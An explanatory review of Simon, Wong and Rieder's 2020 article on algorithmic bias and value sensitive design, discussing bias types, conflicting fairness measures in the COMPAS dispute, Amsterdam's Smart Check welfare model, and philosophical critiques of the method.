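# Judith Simon, Pak-Hang Wong and Gernot Rieder on algorithmic bias and value sensitive design

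## The 2020 article and what it means by bias

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Scholars described it in the 1990s, but it became a public issue only in the second half of the 2010s. Journalists and researchers found it in software for hiring, credit scoring and face recognition, and a dispute broke out over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Computer scientists did more research on fairness in machine learning, in which they look for bias in algorithms and try to design fair ones.

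In December 2020, Simon, Wong and Rieder, three researchers at Universität Hamburg, reviewed that field in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* and compared it with an older school of thought about design. Judith Simon is the university's professor for ethics in information technologies and joined the European Commission's scientific panel on the AI Act in June 2026, according to Universität Hamburg's profile *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon*. Her two co-authors worked in the same research group at the time of the article. Pak-Hang Wong is a philosopher of technology, according to Revista IDEES's *Pak-Hang Wong*, and Gernot Rieder had written his dissertation on big data in public policy, according to Internet Policy Review's *Gernot Rieder*.

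*Internet Policy Review* published the article in a special section on concepts of the digital society. In *Defining concepts of the digital society*, the section's editors, Katzenbach and Bächle (2019), asked for short reference papers that trace a concept's origins and assess its usefulness, written for teachers, policymakers and businesses as well as scholars. They listed "value in design" among the concepts for 2020. So the article is a review of ideas, with no experiment or systematic count of papers, and its claims about what fairness researchers do rest on the works it cites.

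Value sensitive design, the older school, dates from the mid-1990s. It is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology, using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Its practitioners consider the people a technology affects as well as those who use it.

Simon and colleagues think that fairness researchers and value sensitive designers both want to find bias in existing systems and build better ones. Fairness researchers often cite the value sensitive design literature, but Simon and colleagues think they have taken up only parts of it. They argue that fairness researchers take too narrow a view of bias, because they concentrate on prejudice that enters a system from society. They also think fairness researchers give too little attention to disputes over what fairness means, and tend to play those disputes down when presenting a technical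 solution. Their third criticism is that fairness researchers look too little at the wider socio-technical system, meaning the technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it. They argue that fuller use of value sensitive design would help with all of this, but close by insisting that better tools cannot replace the repair of social injustice.

### Systematic and unfair

Simon and colleagues base their account of bias on *Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman, a founder of value sensitive design, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Friedman and Nissenbaum define a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

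Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate this with a program that advises a lender on credit applications. If the program turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, it discriminates against them but is not biased, because a lender may reasonably consider payment history. If it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, it is biased, because a surname has no bearing on whether someone repays.

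Suppose a random glitch corrupts one applicant's record, and this applicant happens to have an ethnic surname. The applicant suffers an injustice. But the glitch could have hit anyone, and a second glitch would be no more likely to hit the same person or someone of the same ethnicity. The program is unreliable but not biased, because the unfairness is not systematic.

The Patriot missile is the opposite case, a systematic error that does not count as bias. During the Gulf War of 1991, American forces used Patriots to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. The Patriot relied on its internal clock to calculate a Scud's position, and the calculation became less precise the longer the system ran without a restart. Friedman and Nissenbaum trace the deaths of at least 28 Americans at Dhahran to this error. They leave it outside their definition because it did not unfairly favour one person over another,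 so bias in their sense is one kind of harm among several and not always the worst.

The words "unreasonable or inappropriate" in the 1996 definition make every finding of bias a moral judgement. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complain that some writers use "bias" as a plain description and others as a reproach, which confuses the debate. They allow for algorithmic biases that are neutral or unobjectionable, whereas the 1996 definition rules out an unobjectionable bias. Simon and colleagues cite both works and stress what they share, so a reader who moves between them has to notice that they define "bias" differently.

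### Three origins of bias, and one booking system

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by its source, and their running example is the airline reservation system. In the 1980s, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo dominated the American market. A travel agent typed in what the customer wanted, and the system ranked the matching flights. Both systems ranked trips higher if a single airline flew every leg. If a traveller was flying from Phoenix to London via New York, with American Airlines for the first leg, the system would rank American's flight from New York to London above the British carrier's, although the traveller had to change planes and clear customs either way. This repeatedly disadvantaged foreign airlines with few or no routes inside the United States.

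*Preexisting bias* comes from society, institutions or individuals and usually exists before anyone builds the system. It can be the prejudice of someone who influences the design or of the culture at large, and Simon and colleagues note that people mostly introduce it unconsciously. If American and United wrote the single-airline preference into their rankings to favour themselves, the bias in Sabre and Apollo was preexisting, because it came from a commercial interest the airlines already had.

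*Technical bias* arises from technical limits or from turning human matters into computable form. Here the limit was the small screen, which showed only two to five flights at a time. Agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so a flight in sixth place was nearly invisible, although the same place on a long printed list might have done the airline little harm. Any ranking rule that regularly pushed the same airlines onto later screens would have harmed them, whatever its designers intended.

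*Emergent bias* appears in use, when knowledge, values or the people using the system differ from what the designers assumed. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a reservation system for airlines that all fly domestic routes. Its preference for single-airline trips treats nobody unfairly until international carriers join. The same rule then puts the newcomers at a disadvantage, though the designers have changed nothing.

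One ranking rule can therefore fall under any of the three types of bias, depending on its history. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, considers this a defect. Her example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that registers when a car hits a bump and reports the location to the people who allocate road repairs. Richer neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so they report more bumps. This bias looks preexisting because the inequality was already there, technical because the app needs certain phones, and emergent because the designers misjudged who would use it. Stinson thinks the types are too coarse and that technical bias in particular is a hodge-podge. She would rather ask at which stage bias enters, from choosing the problem to using the finished model, and ask separately who is responsible.

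The overlap matters little if designers use the types as a list of places to look for bias, as Simon and colleagues recommend. But it makes it harder to measure how much research each type receives. Researchers still use the scheme. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026), for example, takes the three types from both the 1996 paper and the 2020 article.

### Later lists of sources

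Simon and colleagues discuss two newer lists alongside the 1996 types. The first gives four points at which bias can enter data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data. Simon and colleagues draw these from Barocas and Selbst (2014), *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which the California Law Review published in 2016. The least obvious is how the problem is specified. An employer who wants software to find good employees must first turn "good" into something a computer can predict, such as sales or length of service, and the choice may favour some groups over others. Lecture slides entitled *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016) describe this choice of a "target variable" as interpretative work that the data miner must do at the start. The second list is Danks and London's five types of bias. The last column gives the nearest of the 1996 types, though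 the match is only approximate.

| List | Source of bias | What goes wrong | Nearest 1996 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barocas and Selbst | Problem specification | The chosen target disadvantages some groups | Technical |
| | Training data | The examples carry past prejudice or represent some groups badly | Preexisting |
| | Feature selection | The recorded facts describe some people too crudely | Technical |
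| | Proxy variables | A harmless-looking fact tracks membership of a group | Preexisting |
| Danks and London | Training data bias | The examples are skewed | Preexisting |
| | Algorithmic focus bias | The system uses information it should ignore, or the reverse | Technical |
| | Algorithmic processing bias | The procedure itself skews the result | Technical |
| | Transfer context bias | People use the system outside its intended setting | Emergent |
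| | Interpretation bias | People misread what the output means | Emergent |

Proxy variables complicate the otherwise clear example of the credit adviser. A record of unpaid bills is a relevant reason to refuse a loan. But if one ethnic group has much less in savings than another, unpaid bills will correlate with ethnicity to some degree, and the definition alone is not enough to decide whether these refusals are unfair.

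In the table, none of the four entry points from Barocas and Selbst corresponds to emergent bias. They focus on how a model is made, and write in their abstract that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". Danks and London also consider what happens once the system is in use.

### Does fairness research look only at preexisting bias?

The first complaint is roughly about that gap. Its first premise is that fairness researchers look mostly at preexisting bias and ignore technical and emergent bias. Its second is that those two kinds harm people as well. If both are true, correcting the data leaves part of the harm in place, and researchers should use the whole 1996 scheme.

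Simon and colleagues base their claim about the field on a position paper that Roel Dobbe and three co-authors wrote for a 2018 workshop. They observed that the fairness debate had centred on bias already present in training data. They reinterpreted technical bias as a problem of knowledge, and emergent bias as a matter of feedback, in which a system's decisions change the world that supplies its next data. This changes the meaning of emergent bias, since the imagined airline system could become unfair without any feedback loop, just because new airlines appeared.

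One position paper is weak evidence for a judgment about a whole field, though the view it criticizes did have prominent defenders. In June 2020, a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson, who reports the exchange, says LeCun's view is popular among AI researchers.

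Stinson's counterexample is also the best evidence for the second premise. In the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order by surname. The boards could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson also gives figures from the 2000 US census, in which 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. The list of names contained no error and recorded nobody's prejudice, so the boards could not have solved the problem by correcting the data.

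This case is enough to support the conclusion, whatever most researchers study. It does not rule out every technical remedy, since the boards could have drawn the order by lot. Danks and London allow that developers can sometimes compensate for a bias by adjusting the algorithm, and that at other times whoever uses its results has to act differently.

As a description of research in 2025 and 2026, the complaint is least accurate about emergent bias, at least in Dobbe's sense of feedback. A subfield now studies *long-term fairness*, or what happens when a system's decisions change the population it will assess next. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) offers the first taxonomy of that work. Lending is a standard example, because a lender's decisions today shape the credit histories it relies on later. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) cites results in which a rule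 that looks fair at one moment leaves a disadvantaged group worse off later. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of the subfield is that enforcing fairness at every round can fail to achieve it over the whole period, or can even harm the group it should protect.

The subfield is still small, and part of it lies outside fairness research proper. The literature search in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found 75 papers that mention feedback effects, but only 27 investigate them in decision-making systems. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) covers 24 studies, 22 of them on software that recommends items such as films or products, and few of the 24 were published at fairness conferences. *FairSense* (2025) still describes much earlier fairness work as confined to static settings. Philosophers have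 made a similar criticism. *Algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* calls it misguided to focus on target states apart from what happens in deployment. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) explains this habit by suggesting that fairness appeals to engineers because it lets them set aside the social and organisational setting and work on a clean technical problem.

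Research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fits the complaint better. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) traces their biases largely to social prejudice in the training text. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) finds an extensive literature on how bias passes from data into models, most of it diagnostic. Not every result fits, though. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that when Rozado tested 22 language models on hiring for 70 professions, nearly all of them favored women. The cause is unclear, but the result is hard to explain as a simple copy of old prejudice against women. Another study in the same review, however, found that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered wording of job advertisements.

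Researchers do study technical bias, but under other names. Language models that rank job applicants often favour whoever comes first in the list, much as travel agents favoured the first screen. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a small model did well when the suitable résumé came first but showed severe bias overall. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on the task, did not remove the bias. Much of the fine-tuned model's success with first place came from favouring the label "A", which the first résumé always had. A redesigned system removed most of the effect. Whether such a preference is bias in the 1996 sense depends on how the list is ordered. An alphabetical list puts the same families at a disadvantage every time, whereas an applicant who does badly because of a random order resembles the victim of the glitch.

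Researchers who look for discrimination in hiring tend to treat this preference for whoever comes first as noise. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of 18 models, runs each comparison twice with the candidates swapped and averages the results to remove the effect of position and leave that of social background. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from four leading venues and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias. They excluded papers on position bias and other biases unrelated to human identity, so their figures cannot show how much work on technical bias exists.

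## Fairness measures and the limits of technical debiasing

To build a fair system, researchers usually first choose a fairness measure, a statistical quantity that should be equal or nearly equal across groups. They then change the system until it meets that measure. This is technical debiasing, and Simon and colleagues name three points at which it can happen. Before training, developers can change the data the model will learn from. During training, they can change the learning procedure, for instance by treating differences between groups as errors. After training, they can leave the model alone and change its outputs, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

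Reweighting is a popular method for use before training. Developers leave every record as it is but let some records count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the usual formula for a person's weight:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ share of people with both

Suppose a court has records on two groups of 100 defendants each, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B reoffended. Half of the defendants belong to A, and 35% of all defendants reoffended. If group and reoffending were unrelated, 17.5% of the defendants would be reoffenders from A, but 25% are. Each reoffender from A therefore gets a weight of 17.5 ÷ 25 = 0.7, and by the same calculation each reoffender from B gets 1.75. People who did not reoffend get 1.3 in A and about 0.81 in B. In the weighted records both groups reoffend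 at a rate of 35%, so a model trained on them is less likely to treat membership of A as a sign of higher risk.

This correction is sensible if the difference between the groups comes from prejudiced records. If the difference is real, the model will now underestimate the risk in A. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a real difference, using error-free records and a condition that affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The gap between the groups shrank, but about three quarters of the reduction came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm. The minority was affected most because the weights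 pull both groups towards the overall rate, which is close to the majority's. Ionescu and colleagues add that reweighting may correct an error if doctors have failed to record a group's cases, as can happen when they screen some mothers less often for postpartum depression.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over fairness measures began in 2016, when the American newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants the police arrested again within two years. They counted defendants who scored 5 or more as flagged.

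| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value: reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to get a high score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, looked at predictive value instead and considered the program fair because a high score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, Equivant, objects that ProPublica ignored the different base rates, the share of each group that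 reoffends. Simon and colleagues describe Northpointe's defence as roughly equal accuracy, which is a little imprecise, because the measure that conflicts with ProPublica's is predictive value.

Critics also disputed ProPublica's handling of the data. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, attributed the finding of bias to faulty statistics. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists had assembled their dataset, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main finding, but it makes the predictive values given above (63% and 59%) less reliable.

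### Why the two tests collide

In the earlier example, groups A and B have 50 and 20 reoffenders. Suppose a program flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags in each group are correct. In A it flags 40 reoffenders, and since these are 80% of its flags, it flags 50 people in all, 10 of them wrongly. In B it flags 16 reoffenders and 4 other people. A has 50 people who did not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 10/50 = 20%. B has 80, so its rate is 4/80 = 5%. The program passes Northpointe's test because its flags are equally accurate in both groups, but it fails ProPublica's because the false positive rate is four times as high in A as in B.

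Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. If p is a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B, which gives the factor of four. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable once the predictive values matched.

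A developer can sometimes choose where the imbalance falls. The program could lower A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags correct, but it would have to flag far fewer people in A. It would then find only 20% of A's reoffenders, compared with 80% of B's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. A given score must correspond to the same probability of reoffending in both groups, people who reoffend must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Even meeting all three approximately requires data close to one of those exceptions. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without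 a computer.

Outside the exceptions, the theorem rules out equality on all these measures at once, but a step towards equality on one measure does not always worsen the result on another. Better information can reduce several kinds of error together, and groups with similar base rates can come close to equality on every measure.

Chouldechova also shows how the remaining imbalance in error rates can affect people. If judges added ten months to the sentence of everyone with a high score, then with ProPublica's false positive rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a high score may benefit the defendant. Which error matters most therefore depends on what happens to the people a system flags.

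### Is every definition of fairness open to dispute?

Simon and colleagues' second complaint is that fairness researchers neglect disputes over what fairness means. They cite Verma and Rubin, who counted more than twenty definitions in AI research, and Binns, who wrote in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) that the choice of measure raises ethical questions from the start. Binns also thinks most measures have too little philosophical grounding. They cite *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by Corbett-Davies and Goel, for the point that formal definitions differ from what people ordinarily mean by fair. Simon and colleagues conclude that people can contest any formal version of fairness on many grounds.

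The number of definitions is weak evidence of disagreement by itself, since different definitions may suit different uses. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity, which requires a system to select the same share of each group, suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime. The COMPAS dispute is better evidence, because both sides were judging the same program in the same use, and it was mathematically impossible to satisfy both fully. Simon and colleagues describe the dispute but do not cite the impossibility results, which would have strengthened their case.

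Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates does not measure any aspect of fairness. If he is right, ProPublica's comparison was no evidence of unfairness and there is nothing to trade off. The example of groups A and B gives his view some support, since the program was equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups and its flags were equally reliable. Yet a law-abiding member of A is still four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a law-abiding member of B, because of what other members of A do, and many people would call that unfair. Long shows that philosophical argument can count against a popular measure, but not that philosophers agree, so his paper is also an example of the disagreement that Simon and colleagues describe.

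A more practical reply is that law or agreement can settle a definition for a given use. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the law sometimes mandates statistical parity, and an engineer building a system for such a setting does not have to solve a philosophical problem first. This reply counters the idea that disagreement makes it pointless to put fairness into code, since courts and schools act on disputed ideas of fairness every day. But a legal rule can itself be unfair, and it may leave open which groups to compare and whose records to trust. So developers can defend a measure for a particular purpose, provided they say that it is a choice and give their reasons. Wong has argued for making that choice democratically.

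### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what this would require. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for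 them such as postcodes.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures on four measures for the first version of the model. In the formulas, TP is the number of people the model correctly flagged, FP the number it wrongly flagged, and TN the number it correctly did not flag.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
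| Statistical parity: flagged, among all applicants | (TP + FP) / all | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, among those flagged | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, among all applicants | FP / all | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, which is the complement of Northpointe's measure, and non-Dutch applicants on the other three measures, including ProPublica's. The figures also imply that city staff judged about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data to warrant investigation. Neither exception to the theorem came close to applying, because these base rates were far apart and the model made many mistakes.

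The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable people. This argument is reasonable but open to the objection that the false positive share measures wrongly flagged applicants as a share of everyone in the group, including people with real errors in their applications. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, then with the base rates above, a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 26% chance of being flagged, compared with 35% for a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

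The Participation Council, a body of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, objected to the whole project. City employees presented their plan in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 the council told them to stop. It called the use of an algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also considered risk factors such as year of birth discriminatory and worried about the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

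The first trial, on about a year of recent applications, had no consequences for applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Unusually, the city then tested its caseworkers in the same way. Their mistakes fell more often on women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied their bias. It may have learned from how they picked cases, though nobody has shown this. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on thin grounds and other applicants only on strong grounds, the records would show more real errors among the non-Dutch.

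The developers responded with reweighting. Among people whose applications had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and among everyone else they did the reverse. On the trial data, the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal figures for migrants as a whole could still hide discrimination against migrant women.

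In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Employees still checked each flag and made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register. The bias had reversed, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than the caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city's research platform gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

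The cause of the reversal is not established. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off score was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so a model tuned to the training cases would flag too many. This would explain the extra investigations but not why the mistakes moved to other groups. Reweighting can overcorrect. In one of Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, it turned a gap of 0.3 percentage points into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction, though the gap was in missed cases, not false alarms. But Amsterdam's reweighted model had looked balanced on the earlier applications, so something else probably changed too, perhaps the applicants or the way staff judged them. Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot was so small.

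The evidence is also limited. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests, city staff ran them and the journalists received only aggregate results. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier work. There are few similar cases to compare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that outsiders have rarely evaluated systems in use at public bodies.

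Neither the city nor the journalists classified the bias in this case as preexisting, technical or emergent, so any such classification is interpretation. Any prejudice in the old investigations would be preexisting bias. Reducing a caseworker's judgement to a yes-or-no label could have added technical bias. The reversal looks most like emergent bias because it appeared only in use, but this is a guess while the cause is unknown.

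Amsterdam's Smart Check supports Simon and colleagues on one point, because which people the model treated unfairly depended on the fairness measure used. It fits their complaint about developers less well, since the city had discussed its choice of measure and given reasons for it. The pilot's results were still unfair by that measure, and wider agreement on what fairness meant would not have prevented this.

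In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely say that the model did not discriminate, though he and others had wanted about another year to improve it. The city council agreed to stop the project the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, although the city had found that their mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

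## What value sensitive design can and cannot do for fairness

Amsterdam had been designing Smart Check for about two years before it presented its plan to welfare recipients. Designers who follow value sensitive design try to find out early whom a system will affect and what matters to those people. They do this through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which they can carry out in any order and should repeat as they learn more.

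### The three investigations

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out which values are at stake and for whom. Friedman and her colleague David Hendry define a value as anything that matters to people in life, especially in moral questions. They list 13 to start from, including privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias. The designers give each relevant value a working definition and list the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use the system, like a judge who reads a COMPAS score. Indirect stakeholders, like the defendant, are affected by the system without using it. Many of the people fairness researchers worry about are indirect stakeholders, so a designer who consults only users will miss them.

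Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, explain this with an older example from Friedman's group. Cameras film a public plaza on a university campus, and large screens show the live picture to staff in offices without a view. The staff are direct stakeholders and may gain comfort and productivity. The people crossing the plaza are indirect stakeholders and lose some privacy without being asked for consent. Finding such conflicts between values is part of the conceptual investigation.

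In empirical investigations, designers use surveys, interviews, observation and experiments to find out how people understand these values and which they put first. They also compare what people say with what they do. For example, a recruiter may sincerely say that she reads every application in full, while observation shows that she skims most of them. A system based on her description would misrepresent how she works. Designers can use the same methods to check whether the finished system supports the intended values.

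Technical investigations concern the technology itself. Designers either examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or build a new one to support it. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) describes how Friedman's group did both in its work on web cookies between 2000 and 2002. The group developed a model of informed consent and used it to criticise existing systems, then to guide new designs.

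Some designers use a *values hierarchy* to turn a value into norms and the norms into design requirements. For Smart Check, the value would be fairness. One designer might adopt the norm that no group should bear more than its share of needless investigations, and so require equal false positive shares. Another might start from the norm that innocent people in every group should run the same risk of being investigated, and require equal false positive rates instead. The hierarchy makes it easy to see where the two designers disagree, but it gives them no reason to prefer either norm.

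Simon and colleagues expect the full method to lead fairness researchers to examine what fairness means before putting it into code, consider people who never use the system, and work with philosophers, social scientists and legal scholars. Simon and colleagues admit that interdisciplinary teams are difficult to run and need a lot of resources. They give no example of a project in which the method made an algorithm fairer, so they have not shown that it delivers these benefits.

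### A test case in recruitment

A later study of online hiring gives a better idea of what the method can contribute. In *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, He, Deng and colleagues (2025) began with the complaints of job seekers on r/jobs, a large Reddit forum about finding and leaving jobs. They collected 388,108 posts from 2019 to 2023 and kept 216,441 after dropping deleted or removed posts. They labelled 1,000 posts by hand and used them to train a language model, which classified 28,567 posts as expressing concerns about fairness in hiring. Two researchers analysed 870 posts closely, until no new kinds of complaint appeared, and then checked another 100.

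He and colleagues used a broad idea of fairness. They included a post if it concerned the outcome of an application, the procedure, how people treated the applicant or the information the applicant received. The measures in the COMPAS dispute cover only outcomes. The researchers sorted the complaints into four themes and made 21 design proposals, some of which appear in the table.

| Theme | Examples of complaints | Example of a proposal |
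|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by personal attributes, including some that the law does not protect | Age, hairstyle, having children, living in another area | Prompt employers to consider whether they need photos or videos |
| Interaction bias | A résumé's layout; the first interviewee being easier to remember | Extract the content of résumés and anonymise it before anyone assesses it |
| Improper interpretation of qualifications | Foreign degrees, short jobs, criminal charges that were later dropped | Let applicants explain unusual records in their own words |
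| Power imbalance | Employers who stop replying or give no reason for a rejection | Show applicants how far their application has got and why it failed |

One complaint shows how the investigations fit together. In the empirical investigation, the researchers found that some applicants, particularly those who had studied in the Global South, could not find their university in a form's database. In the conceptual investigation, they linked this to inclusion and accessibility, and in the technical one they proposed a text field for unlisted universities. They also proposed measuring "input fairness" by checking who gets into the applicant pool. A developer who only compares error rates could easily overlook this problem, because people who give up on the form never appear in the data.

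He and his colleagues call the result a conceptual framework and leave building and testing their proposals to later work. For their technical investigation, they compared the complaints with research on existing systems and derived suggestions from it. So the study is good evidence that the method can uncover problems that common fairness measures leave out, but it cannot show that the proposed remedies work.

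The empirical part also has limits. It relies on what people say in forum posts, and rejected applicants can rarely see why an employer rejected them. He and colleagues note that posters typically had no direct evidence of interaction bias. Nearly half of Reddit's users are in the United States, and the forum may underrepresent older, low-income and blue-collar job seekers. The researchers did not interview recruiters, who use these systems every day. The four people who worked on the designs had backgrounds in human-computer interaction and AI, a narrower mix than Simon and colleagues recommend.

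The job seekers also wanted things that are hard to combine. Some wanted standard procedures, so that a recruiter's personal impressions would count for less, while others wanted recruiters to consider their individual circumstances. He and colleagues recommend working towards a compromise over several rounds of design, but they give no principle for deciding whose wishes should prevail.

### Does what people value show what is right?

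Philosophers have long criticised the method for this gap. In 2010, Manders-Huits objected that it offers no way to tell genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren (2018) develop the objection in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*. An empirical investigation can show that people hold a value, but not that they ought to hold it. Philosophers call inferring the second from the first the *naturalistic fallacy*. When values conflict, designers need reasons to favour some over others, and Jacobs and Huldtgren conclude that these reasons must come from an ethical theory.

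If a survey found that most recruiters and most applicants see nothing wrong with rejecting people with gaps in their employment, that would not settle whether it is fair to reject someone who stopped working because of an illness. This matters especially for fairness, because a majority may be comfortable with a practice that harms a minority.

Jacobs and Huldtgren also worry about the designers' own values. Designers decide whom to consult and how to interpret the answers. If they do not state their moral assumptions, their conclusions can look more impartial than they are. Naming an ethical theory at the start would make those assumptions visible.

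Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer a *mid-level theory*, a small set of ethical principles for a particular field. Designers would spell out what each principle requires in their situation and weigh the principles where they conflict. The usual model is medical ethics, where a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may disagree about the foundations of morality and still agree that doctors should respect a patient's autonomy. Jacobs and Huldtgren think very general principles, such as the utilitarian principle of utility, are too abstract to settle a particular design question. Reasoning from one case to another does not solve the problem either, since designers still need a norm to decide which similarities matter.

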